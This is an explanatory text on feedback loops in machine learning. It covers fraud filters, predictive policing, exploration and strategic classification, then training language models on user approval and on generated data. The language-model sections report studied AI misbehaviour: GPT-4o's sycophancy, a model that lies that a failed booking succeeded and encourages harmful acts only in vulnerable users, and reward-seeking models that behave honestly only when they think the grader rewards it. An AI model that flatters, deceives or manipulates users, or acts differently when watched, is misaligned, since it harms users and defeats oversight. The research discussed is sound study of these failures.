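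The theorem's condition holds in this example, since ε is 0.8 and γ/β is 1. This guarantees convergence but not a good result. *Performative Prediction* also proves that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is small when feedback is weak, but in this example it is 1.6, which is wider than the whole range of θ.

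### How many releases stability takes

The convergence theorem requires that a small change in the model cause only a small change in the data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, object that this condition fails wherever people act on a threshold, as when a doctor treats every patient above a certain risk. The fraud filter also blocks payments that score above a threshold, so a tiny change in a payment's score can decide whether it goes through.

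When a model's predictions change the outcomes it learns from, there may be no stable model. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 whenever it is lower, retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1, and no prediction matches the outcome it produces.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the company choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produces. In the example, the company could predict 0.5 half the time and 0.499 the other half. Half the outcomes are then 0 and half are 1, and the average squared error is 0.2505. No single prediction could get below 0.25 on those data, so the mixture is almost stable.

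The pair's earlier paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), showed that ordinary online learning methods find such mixtures no matter how the data react. But with those methods, the number of models the company has to deploy grows as a power of 1/α, where α is how far the mixture may fall short of the best single model. The new method needs about d log(1/α) deployments for a model with d parameters, because each deployment reveals the direction in which the loss falls, which lets the method discard a large part of the remaining parameter space. Making α ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying them. The pair also prove that when α is below 1/d, no method can do much better in the worst case.

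If the loss and the data meet the 2020 conditions, the company can also average the parameters of the mixture to get a single stable model. This works even when ε is exactly γ/β, a case the earlier theorem does not cover.

These results are mainly useful for small models. Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. With 50 parameters and α = 0.01, d log(1/α) is about 230, so reaching stability would take years, even ignoring constant factors. The method also requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Farina and Perdomo give an example with a non-convex loss in which even approximately stable mixtures do not exist. A stable mixture, like a stable model, can also still have a high loss.

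### What retraining selects for

If feedback is strong, one might expect retraining to amplify whatever the first model happened to favour. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that it can do the opposite. Hardt splits the outcome into a part that doesn't depend on the model, called the stable signal, and a part proportional to the prediction. For the video, these are the 10 minutes and the εθ minutes. Adding a penalty δ on large predictions changes the update to

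θ(next) = (10 + εθ) / (1 + δ)

With δ = 1, the predictions settle at 12.5, even with ε = 1.2, which made them grow without limit before. A second video with a stable signal of 5 settles at 6.25. The better video's prediction ends up twice as high as the other's, even if the site began by promoting the worse one. Hardt proves that this holds for positive feedback of any strength, provided the penalty is large enough, and extends the argument to language models trained partly on generated text. The predictions are right only relative to each other, since people watch the first video for 10 + 1.2 × 12.5 = 25 minutes.

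The good ranking depends on promotion helping every video equally. If the effect differs between videos, each has its own ε, and Hardt's formula gives its final value as its stable signal divided by 1 + δ − ε. A video with a stable signal of 10 and ε = 0.2 then settles at 5.6, while one with a stable signal of 8 and ε = 1.2 settles at 10. Retraining favours the second video because it gains more from promotion, even though people would otherwise prefer the first.

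The argument also assumes that outcomes keep arriving for every kind of case, and many systems prevent this by their own decisions.

### Missing labels

The payment company's logs lack the outcomes of blocked payments. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) lists similar gaps in hiring and lending. Employers learn how well people work only if they hire them, and lenders learn who repays only from the people they lend to.

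This makes some errors permanent but lets later data correct others. A missed fraud costs the company €100 and a blocked honest payment costs €5, so blocking is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent. Suppose a new group of shops has a true fraud rate of 1 per cent, but 3 of its first 50 payments are fraudulent. The estimated rate is 6 per cent, so the filter blocks the whole group, no more outcomes arrive, and the estimate stays at 6 per cent. If the filter had underestimated the risk instead, payments would have continued and disputes would have corrected the estimate. The chance of three or more frauds in 50 payments at this true rate is about 1.4 per cent, so the company would wrongly block about 14 of every 1,000 such groups.

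The company also has to decide what to do with blocked payments when it builds the next training set. If it labels them all as fraud, the model learns to repeat its own decisions. At the offline test's rates, the filter blocks 180 frauds and 100 honest payments in every 100,000, so 36 per cent of these labels would be wrong, and the filter would appear to make no false alarms. If the company leaves blocked payments out, the training set has hardly any examples of the frauds the filter is best at catching, and the next version may let such frauds through again until the disputes come in.

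People also drop out of the data when they choose to stop using a product. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that understand non-native speakers poorly. Those speakers leave, so the next version learns from even fewer of them. Average accuracy may rise because the users with the worst results are gone.

### Predictive policing

The best-known analysis of a missing-label loop is about software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Officers find crime only where they go, and what they record affects where they are sent next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls.

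A town has one officer and two areas, A and B. It keeps an urn of balls that stand for recorded crimes, red for A and black for B. Each day the town draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the town adds another ball of the same colour. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a random value, and the starting balls determine how likely each value is. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. With 60 balls of one colour and 40 of the other, the split will probably settle near 60 to 40, so the old imbalance persists even though the crime rates are equal.

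Ensign and colleagues proved that if the rates differ at all, the share of balls belonging to the area with the higher rate tends to 100 per cent. Suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. When the urn is evenly split, B supplies 52.4 per cent of new balls, which is its fair share. But these balls bring more visits to B, and once B has 52.4 per cent of the balls in the urn, it supplies 54.8 per cent of the new ones.

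That result describes the limit, which can take extremely long to approach. If both areas start with one ball and grow at their average rates, B reaches 90 per cent only after more than 30 billion recorded crimes. Over any real period, early luck and old records would matter far more than a difference of one percentage point. The runaway is faster when the rates differ more or when the system forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug offences a day, and gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of vanishing after every round. The busier area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but over the 1,000 simulated days it came to receive practically all.

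The correction is to discard some of the records. If officers go to A 90 per cent of the time, the town ignores 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. New balls for A then arrive in proportion to 0.9 × 0.1 × A's crime rate, and those for B in proportion to 0.1 × 0.9 × B's. Both crime rates are multiplied by 0.09, so the split between new balls depends only on the crime rates. Inverse propensity weighting has the same effect, but it keeps every record and gives less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas. In the Oakland simulations, discarding records brought the urn close to the right split. It did the same for a version of PredPol, then a leading commercial product, though the results remained noisy.

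The correction discards 82 per cent of discoveries when patrols are split 90 to 10 between two areas with equal crime rates, and it has no data from an area that officers never visit. It also assumes that officers discover the same share of crime wherever they go. If they search people more often in one area, they will find more crime there per visit, and the model will learn that difference despite the correction. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may fail once discovered and reported crimes no longer track the true rates.

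### Objections to the policing loop

The main objection is that most real systems learn from crimes the public reports, which don't depend on where the police are. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler raise it in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, and Ensign and colleagues' own equations give it a good deal of support. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the busier Oakland area gets 59.9 per cent of patrols instead of the correct 56.7. According to figures cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report around 80 per cent of recorded crimes, and police on the scene about 6 per cent. If 6 per cent of records come from patrols, the equations give an error of less than half a percentage point. Runaway feedback is therefore a serious concern for offences such as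 drug use, which victims rarely report, and a much smaller one for burglary.

But crime reports from the public are also biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which the software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims report less, regardless of the true amount of crime. Those districts would get too little protection, whereas the usual worry is excessive policing.

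Brantingham and colleagues also had evidence from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small target areas. Either the algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random each day, had chosen the areas, and the officers didn't know which. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. About twice as many arrests took place inside the target areas on the algorithm's days, but much more crime occurred there too, so arrests per crime were unchanged in two divisions and lower in the third.

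Two of the three researchers were founders and directors of PredPol. A more basic limitation is that the trial compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had the same biases. The trial also couldn't detect a feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions, so any effect on the records would have influenced both.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days in Baltimore and also found feedback in the older practice of concentrating police on places with many past crimes. The predictive system was fairer and more accurate on average over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some runs it sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city and its records.

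Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020 after its police inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. According to R Street's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, stand-alone products like it have largely receded, and vendors now build prediction into broader packages.

### Random exploration

The most direct remedy for missing labels is exploration, which means making a small share of decisions at random, including ones the model would not have chosen. If the company lets through a random 1 per cent of blocked payments, as it could for off-policy evaluation, a wrongly blocked group of shops with 1,000 payments a month produces ten outcomes a month. The estimate for the unlucky group, 3 frauds in 50, drops below the 4.8 per cent threshold after 14 more honest payments, so its payments could be accepted again within a few months, allowing for the time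 disputes take.

Most of the €180 that this costs per 100,000 payments comes from letting through payments that are almost certainly fraudulent, which teach the company little. Letting through a payment with a 60 per cent chance of fraud costs €58 on average, while letting through one from the wrongly blocked shops earns €3.95 more than blocking it. It therefore makes sense to let through a larger share of payments near the threshold and a smaller share of those with very high scores, as long as the company records the probability of letting each one through so that it can reweight the data later.

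A site can explore on a list of results while losing few clicks. In the context where the top item never changes, it could reverse the order on 10 per cent of pages. This loses about 1 per cent of clicks if the better item was already on top, and increases clicks if it wasn't.

However, simply adding these pages to the training data doesn't fix the model. When the worse item is on top 90 per cent of the time, the old position effects still give that item an estimated appeal of 0.112, against 0.092 for the better one. To rank the better item first, the site has to either use the random pages to measure the position effects again or reweight the records so that each order counts equally.

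Other parts of a product can also undo exploration without anyone noticing. Bottou imagined one team that shows some random recommendations to learn about them, and another that chooses fonts. The second team's model predicts that people won't click on most of the random items, so it prints them in smaller type, and they get even fewer clicks. The first team concludes that there is little left to discover and cuts back its exploration. Both teams have followed good practice, and Bottou doubted that closer management could prevent such problems in a company with many teams.

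In lending or medicine, exploration can harm people as well as the company. A loan granted at random to someone who is likely to default can leave that person in debt, and a hospital can't withhold treatment from high-risk patients just to see whether its predictions were right. Exploration in these fields may have to be limited to cases where it is unclear which decision is better.

### Control traffic and feedback detection

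A company can also keep a small group of users outside the model's influence. The payment company, for example, could exempt 1 per cent of cards from the filter's blocks. It would then see the outcome of every payment on those cards. Because the same cards stay in the group for a while, comparing them with other cards also shows slower reactions, such as customers giving up on a card after repeated blocks. Exploration that picks payments one at a time misses these reactions.

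Without the filter, the average loss is 20 cents per payment instead of 2.5, so the control group costs €175 for every 100,000 payments the company handles. Like a canary release of the same size, the group has only about two frauds a day. To measure the fraud rate to within about 20 per cent, the company needs about 100 frauds, which takes 50 days and costs €8,750. Some of a model's effects also reach the control group. For example, drivers who don't use a navigation service still sit in the traffic jams it causes.

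A site can estimate the strength of the feedback from its retraining history. Hardt shows that two consecutive retrainings are enough when the simple update rule holds. If the video predictions go from 10 to 15 to 17.5, the second change is half the first, so ε is 0.5. The site can then calculate the stable value, 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20, and switch to it directly. For the sequence 10, 22, 36.4, the same calculation gives an ε of 1.2, so the site can detect runaway predictions while they are still growing.

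This estimate works only if nothing else changes between retrainings. Suppose a holiday raises the stable signal from 10 to 12 minutes before the second retraining. The predictions are then 10, 15 and 19.5, and the estimate of ε is 0.9 instead of 0.5. Hardt notes this limitation. Randomly varying some predictions during the same period would separate the model's effect from the holiday's, but this is a form of exploration and has the same drawbacks.

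Falling error is a less obvious warning sign. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) analyses systems whose users follow the predictions closely, such as a house-price model that buyers and sellers rely on. Sale prices move towards the predictions, so the model's measured errors can shrink towards zero even if it has learned nothing more about what houses are worth. The experiments used only synthetic data, so they don't show how common this is. A company can check for the effect by comparing the model's errors on sales where the parties saw its estimate with its errors on sales where they didn't. If the errors are falling only on sales where the parties saw the estimate, the model is probably influencing prices rather than getting better at predicting them.

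## Training on user approval and on the model's own output

Language models also have feedback loops. Users rate a chatbot's answers, and the developer trains the next version to get better ratings. Chatbots also write a growing share of the web, where developers collect training text. Ratings can reward the wrong thing, and a model trained on generated text can learn the errors of the model that wrote it.

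### What the highest score selects

A developer can't directly measure how much good an answer does, so it uses a proxy, a measurable substitute such as a thumbs-up. Write the score an answer receives as

S = V + E

where V is the answer's true value and E is the error in the score. An answer can score high because V is high or because E is high, so anyone who picks the highest score selects for both. Suppose V and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 answers has an expected score of 3.5, and half of that is error. With 10,000 answers the expected score is 5.4, and half is still error. Selecting harder does find better answers here, but they are only half as good as they look.

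The result is much worse if a few ratings have very large errors. In another invented example, ratings are accurate except for one answer in 1,000, which flatters the user. A flattering answer has a true value of −1, but its rating is 10 points too high. The true values of the other answers vary as before.

| Answers compared | Chance that a flattering one wins | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
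|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 9.0 | −1.0 |

The score keeps rising, but the true value peaks and then falls below that of an answer picked at random. An engineer who checked 100 random ratings would probably find no errors. Reinforcement learning samples many answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so long training can have a similar effect to picking the highest-scoring answer out of 10,000.

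### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The company first trained each update on examples of good answers, then used reinforcement learning to increase its scores on several reward signals. These covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's published guidelines, and whether users liked them. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

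OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). It calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that separates the new signal's effect from those of the other changes. The company had also seen ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

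Adding a new training signal can weaken an existing one just by reducing its share of the total. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the candid answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. At 40 per cent, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though the primary signal still scores the candid answer higher.

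Before release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new version, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' reaction outweighed the testers' doubts.

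The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good. In the formula, the test and the reward signal shared the error E, so a larger test would only have measured the inflated score more precisely.

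The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days affected many conversations.

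In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's own account, Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its testers. That is reasonable, but he is judging in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they have vague doubts about most updates, a rule that every doubt blocks a release would stop most of them.

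OpenAI's new rules partly do this. The company can now block a release over behaviour problems, including deception and personality, based on testers' judgement, even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

Its first, shorter account had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said that long-term satisfaction would get more weight. That change should help when people come to regret advice they liked at the time. But long-term satisfaction is also a proxy, since a user may stay satisfied for years after a chatbot persuades them to drop a good friend.

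OpenAI later measured less sycophancy in its models. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early measurements of live use, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent rarer with GPT-5 for free users and 75 per cent rarer for paying users.

Training on user approval still rewards sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers about personal conflicts left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants still rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. These results concern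 models from 2025, but the participants' preferences will probably change more slowly than the models.

### Flattering only the users who reward it

A model can learn to treat users differently according to what each will reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users, before the GPT-4o incident, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the conversations rated especially good or bad.

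In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to do so.

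Few real users would reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users doing so. Descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this minority and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouragement earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else, while good advice earns the reverse. A model that always gives good advice averages 0.96, while one that adapts to the user averages 1. Training can pick up this small but consistent difference if the conversation contains any clue about who is vulnerable. This is less of a risk with paid raters, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

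Harm to so few users barely changes an average, as with Anthropic's routing error. After training in which 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model scored no differently than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the scores on those tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by questioning the weather at their destination.

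These experiments show what training can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens in products. The researchers had no real users, chose settings where they expected trouble, and acknowledged that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They found similar harm in models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### Models that side with their grader

The reward in these experiments came from users. For tasks such as programming, it usually comes from an automated grader that runs tests or scores the result. A model may learn to do the task, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

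Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive AI behaviour. They wrote thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain feature of code, such as double quotation marks, while users prefer the alternative. The other copy learned the opposite. If R is the share of programs that contain the feature, the measure is

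Gap = logit R(grader for, users against) − logit R(grader against, users for)

The logit of a share R is the logarithm of its odds, R / (1 − R), which keeps the measure sensitive when R is close to 0 or 1. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

The design needs both opposing beliefs. When Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preference in early trials, models inferred that the others shared it, so a model that started using double quotation marks after learning that the grader liked them might have been trying to please users. The team put the beliefs into training documents because a model that reads an odd preference in its instructions may suspect a test. As a check, they trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

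They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved versions, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. In comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, the gap changed little.

In a more serious test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed, with one wanting the task completed and the other wanting honesty.

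| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion didn't make it less honest. It became far more honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though the documents said that the company's leaders wanted the opposite. Good behaviour in a test may therefore depend on what the model thinks the test rewards, which would make it a poor guide to what the model will do when it thinks nobody is grading.

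Training a model to cheat on tests made the effect stronger. In gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

There are good reasons to be cautious about generalizing this result. The o3 checkpoints are not the product that OpenAI released, the upward trend varied between evaluations, and the fake documents may have favoured one party in a way the team didn't notice. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. We can't tell from one failed replication on a different model whether the first result was specific to o3 or Olmo's training was too different to produce it.

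However, other developers have seen related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found traces of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. In some of these episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading, so a developer who read only the reasoning would miss them.

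### Which behaviours spread in training

Whether reward-seeking takes over depends partly on how common it is at the start. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a model from population genetics to predict how behaviours spread in a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. With each batch, a behaviour gains weight as follows:

Gain in log-weight = c · p · A

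Here p is the share of answers that show the behaviour, A is their average reward relative to the group, and c is a constant of the training recipe. If such answers earn g more reward than the rest, A is (1 − p)g, so the log-odds of the behaviour grow by 2cg · p(1 − p) per batch. A behaviour in half of all answers therefore spreads 25 times as fast as an equally rewarding one in 1 per cent of them, and a behaviour that never appears can't spread. The report found that starting frequency and reward together predicted the outcome better than starting frequency alone.

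Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to help developers address the cause of a misaligned trait.

The variety of the training tasks may be one such pressure. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a run has 100,000 attempts in a single environment, a skill that works only there can improve on every attempt. If the attempts are spread across 1,000 environments, each local skill gets 100 attempts to improve, while skill at working out what the grader rewards can still improve on all 100,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking then comes to dominate even if it was rare at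 the start, provided it gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the local skills do.

Those are large assumptions. Reading instructions carefully also works on every task, so variety could equally favour a model that does what its users intend. The toy model leaves this out because it classes every attempt as either reward-seeking or local skill. Developers often remove a shortcut by adding tasks where it fails. If the hypothesis holds, though, this method is less effective, because a model that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards will earn full reward on the new tasks as well.

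### Training on generated data

A model that learns from generated text has a different problem, which appears even when nobody scores the text. The simplest example fits a normal distribution to 100 numbers, draws 100 new numbers from the fitted distribution, fits again, and so on. A fit to n numbers takes their average as its centre, and numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true centre. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is therefore too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n on average. With n = 100:

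Expected variance after k rounds = 0.99ᵏ × original variance

After 100 rounds, about 37 per cent of the original variance remains on average. A few runs that keep much more pull that average up, and in a typical run only about 13 per cent remains. Rare cases disappear first. If the centre stayed in place, values more than three of the original standard deviations from it would go from one draw in 370 to about one in 1.4 million at the average variance. But the centre also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

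In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in language models and called it model collapse. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new training set, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

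Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the decline comes from discarding the old data. They proved for linear regression that the error caused by noise grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each generated dataset replaces the last. If each new dataset is instead added to the earlier ones, that error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first-round value. Their experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

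The normal distribution shows why. If the statistician keeps all the numbers and adds 100 new ones each time, round i multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100i²). Later rounds have little effect because each new batch is a smaller part of the total, so the expected variance never falls below about 98.4 per cent of the original. The first 100 real numbers act like the stable signal in Hardt's account of retraining, since they don't depend on any model.

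In practice, developers mostly keep their earlier data rather than replace it. They still have the text they collected before chatbots became common, people continue to write, and nobody trains a new model solely on the unfiltered output of the last. For reasons like these, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the most alarming predictions assume unrealistic conditions. Language models have also kept improving as generated text has spread, but they could still be getting worse on rare subjects or in small languages, which hardly affect average scores.

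But developers don't keep everything either, because limited computing power restricts how much text they can train on. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan and colleagues tested this by training each generation on a fixed-size sample from all the data so far. Performance declined slowly and then seemed to level off, but it was worse than when they trained on all the data. Avoiding collapse is also a modest standard. A model whose error stays within 1.64 times its starting value hasn't collapsed, but more real data would have been better.

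### Selecting among generated answers

Developers usually filter generated text before training on it, and the results depend heavily on the filter. For many maths and coding problems, a program can check each answer and remove errors that training on unfiltered text would pass on. Filtering by user approval also selects for whatever users wrongly like, and each round of training repeats that selection.

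Suppose 10 per cent of a chatbot's answers flatter the user. Users approve of 80 per cent of flattering answers and 60 per cent of candid ones, and the developer trains the next version to reproduce the mix of approved answers. The odds of flattery then rise by a third each round:

| Round | Flattering answers, approved output only | Flattering answers, half original data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
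| 1 | 13% | 11% |
| 10 | 66% | 14% |

In the last column, half of each training set consists of the original answers, 10 per cent of which are flattering, and the share of flattering answers settles just below 14 per cent. The original data limit the drift but don't remove it, because users still approve of flattery more often than candour. To get the share back to 10 per cent, the developer would have to correct the ratings, for example by giving each approved flattering answer three-quarters of the weight of a candid one. That requires a way to recognise flattery that doesn't rely on the same users' approval.

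## How attacks, mismatch and feedback combine

People who know that a model will judge them often change its inputs. They choose those inputs as an attacker would, the inputs no longer resemble the training data, and the change happens only because someone deployed the model. All three causes of failure then operate at once, and fixing one can make another worse.

### When applicants know the threshold

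*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced a standard model of how people change what a classifier measures about them to get a better result. It opens with the finding that students do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used the number of books to select students, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

The model is a two-move game in which the operator publishes a classifier and each applicant can then pay to change their features. Like the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game, an applicant who would otherwise be rejected makes the cheapest change that gets them accepted, if it costs less than acceptance is worth to them.

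An applicant, unlike a card thief, may well deserve to be accepted. The change does not affect what the applicant deserves, since owning books without reading them doesn't make someone a better student. The operator tries to choose the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded to it.

This invented case is a larger version of an example in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020). The payment company offers faster payouts to shops whose trust score reaches a published threshold. There is one shop at each score from 0 to 99, and those at 50 or above are trustworthy. Any shop can raise its score by buying reviews at €100 a point. Faster payouts are worth €1,000 to each shop, so a shop will buy at most nine points.

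| Threshold | Untrustworthy shops accepted | Amount trustworthy shops pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | €0 |
| 55 | 4 | €1,500 |
| 59 | 0 | €4,500 |

With a threshold of 50, shops that score 41 to 49 buy reviews to qualify. If the company raises the threshold to 59, those shops can no longer afford enough reviews, and the company makes no mistakes. But trustworthy shops that score 50 to 58 now have to buy reviews to qualify, even though they already deserve to.

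*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls the average cost to a deserving applicant the social burden. At a threshold of 59, it is €90 per trustworthy shop. The paper proves that if better-looking features always cost more to reach, an operator can't improve on the ordinary threshold's accuracy without increasing this burden. In the example, each improvement also costs more than the last. Moving the threshold from 50 to 51 excludes one untrustworthy shop and costs the trustworthy ones €100, while moving it from 58 to 59 excludes one more and costs them another €900. Milli and colleagues therefore argue that the right threshold often lies between the two extremes.

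Raising a score can also cost some shops more than others. If new shops have to pay €150 a point, they can afford only six points, so trustworthy new shops scoring 50 to 52 can't reach 59.

A company that retrains without anticipating how shops will respond will settle on a threshold that is too low. Suppose it accepts a score only if most of the shops with that score have turned out to be trustworthy. At first, ten shops report exactly 50, and nine of them paid to raise their scores, so the company raises the threshold to 51. The shops respond, and the process repeats until the threshold reaches 55, where six of the ten shops there are trustworthy. Retraining no longer changes the threshold, so it is a stable point in the sense of performative prediction. But the company still accepts four untrustworthy shops, and it would make fewer mistakes with a threshold of 59.

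Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a near-optimal classifier when each state has its own price, as owning a given number of books does. They proved that for general costs, even approximating the optimum is computationally hard. On review spam from a Brazilian social network, their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed it only slightly and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. Their model doesn't cover changes that make an applicant more deserving. If shops could raise their scores only by treating customers better, a higher threshold might be worth the burden on them.

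### Poisoning the next version

Evasion changes the input to the current model, while data poisoning uses the feedback loop to change what the next version learns.

The usual example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes filtering, user studies and stress tests before its March 2016 launch on Twitter. Within 24 hours, a group of users had carried out what the company called a coordinated attack and Tay was posting offensive messages, so Microsoft took it offline.

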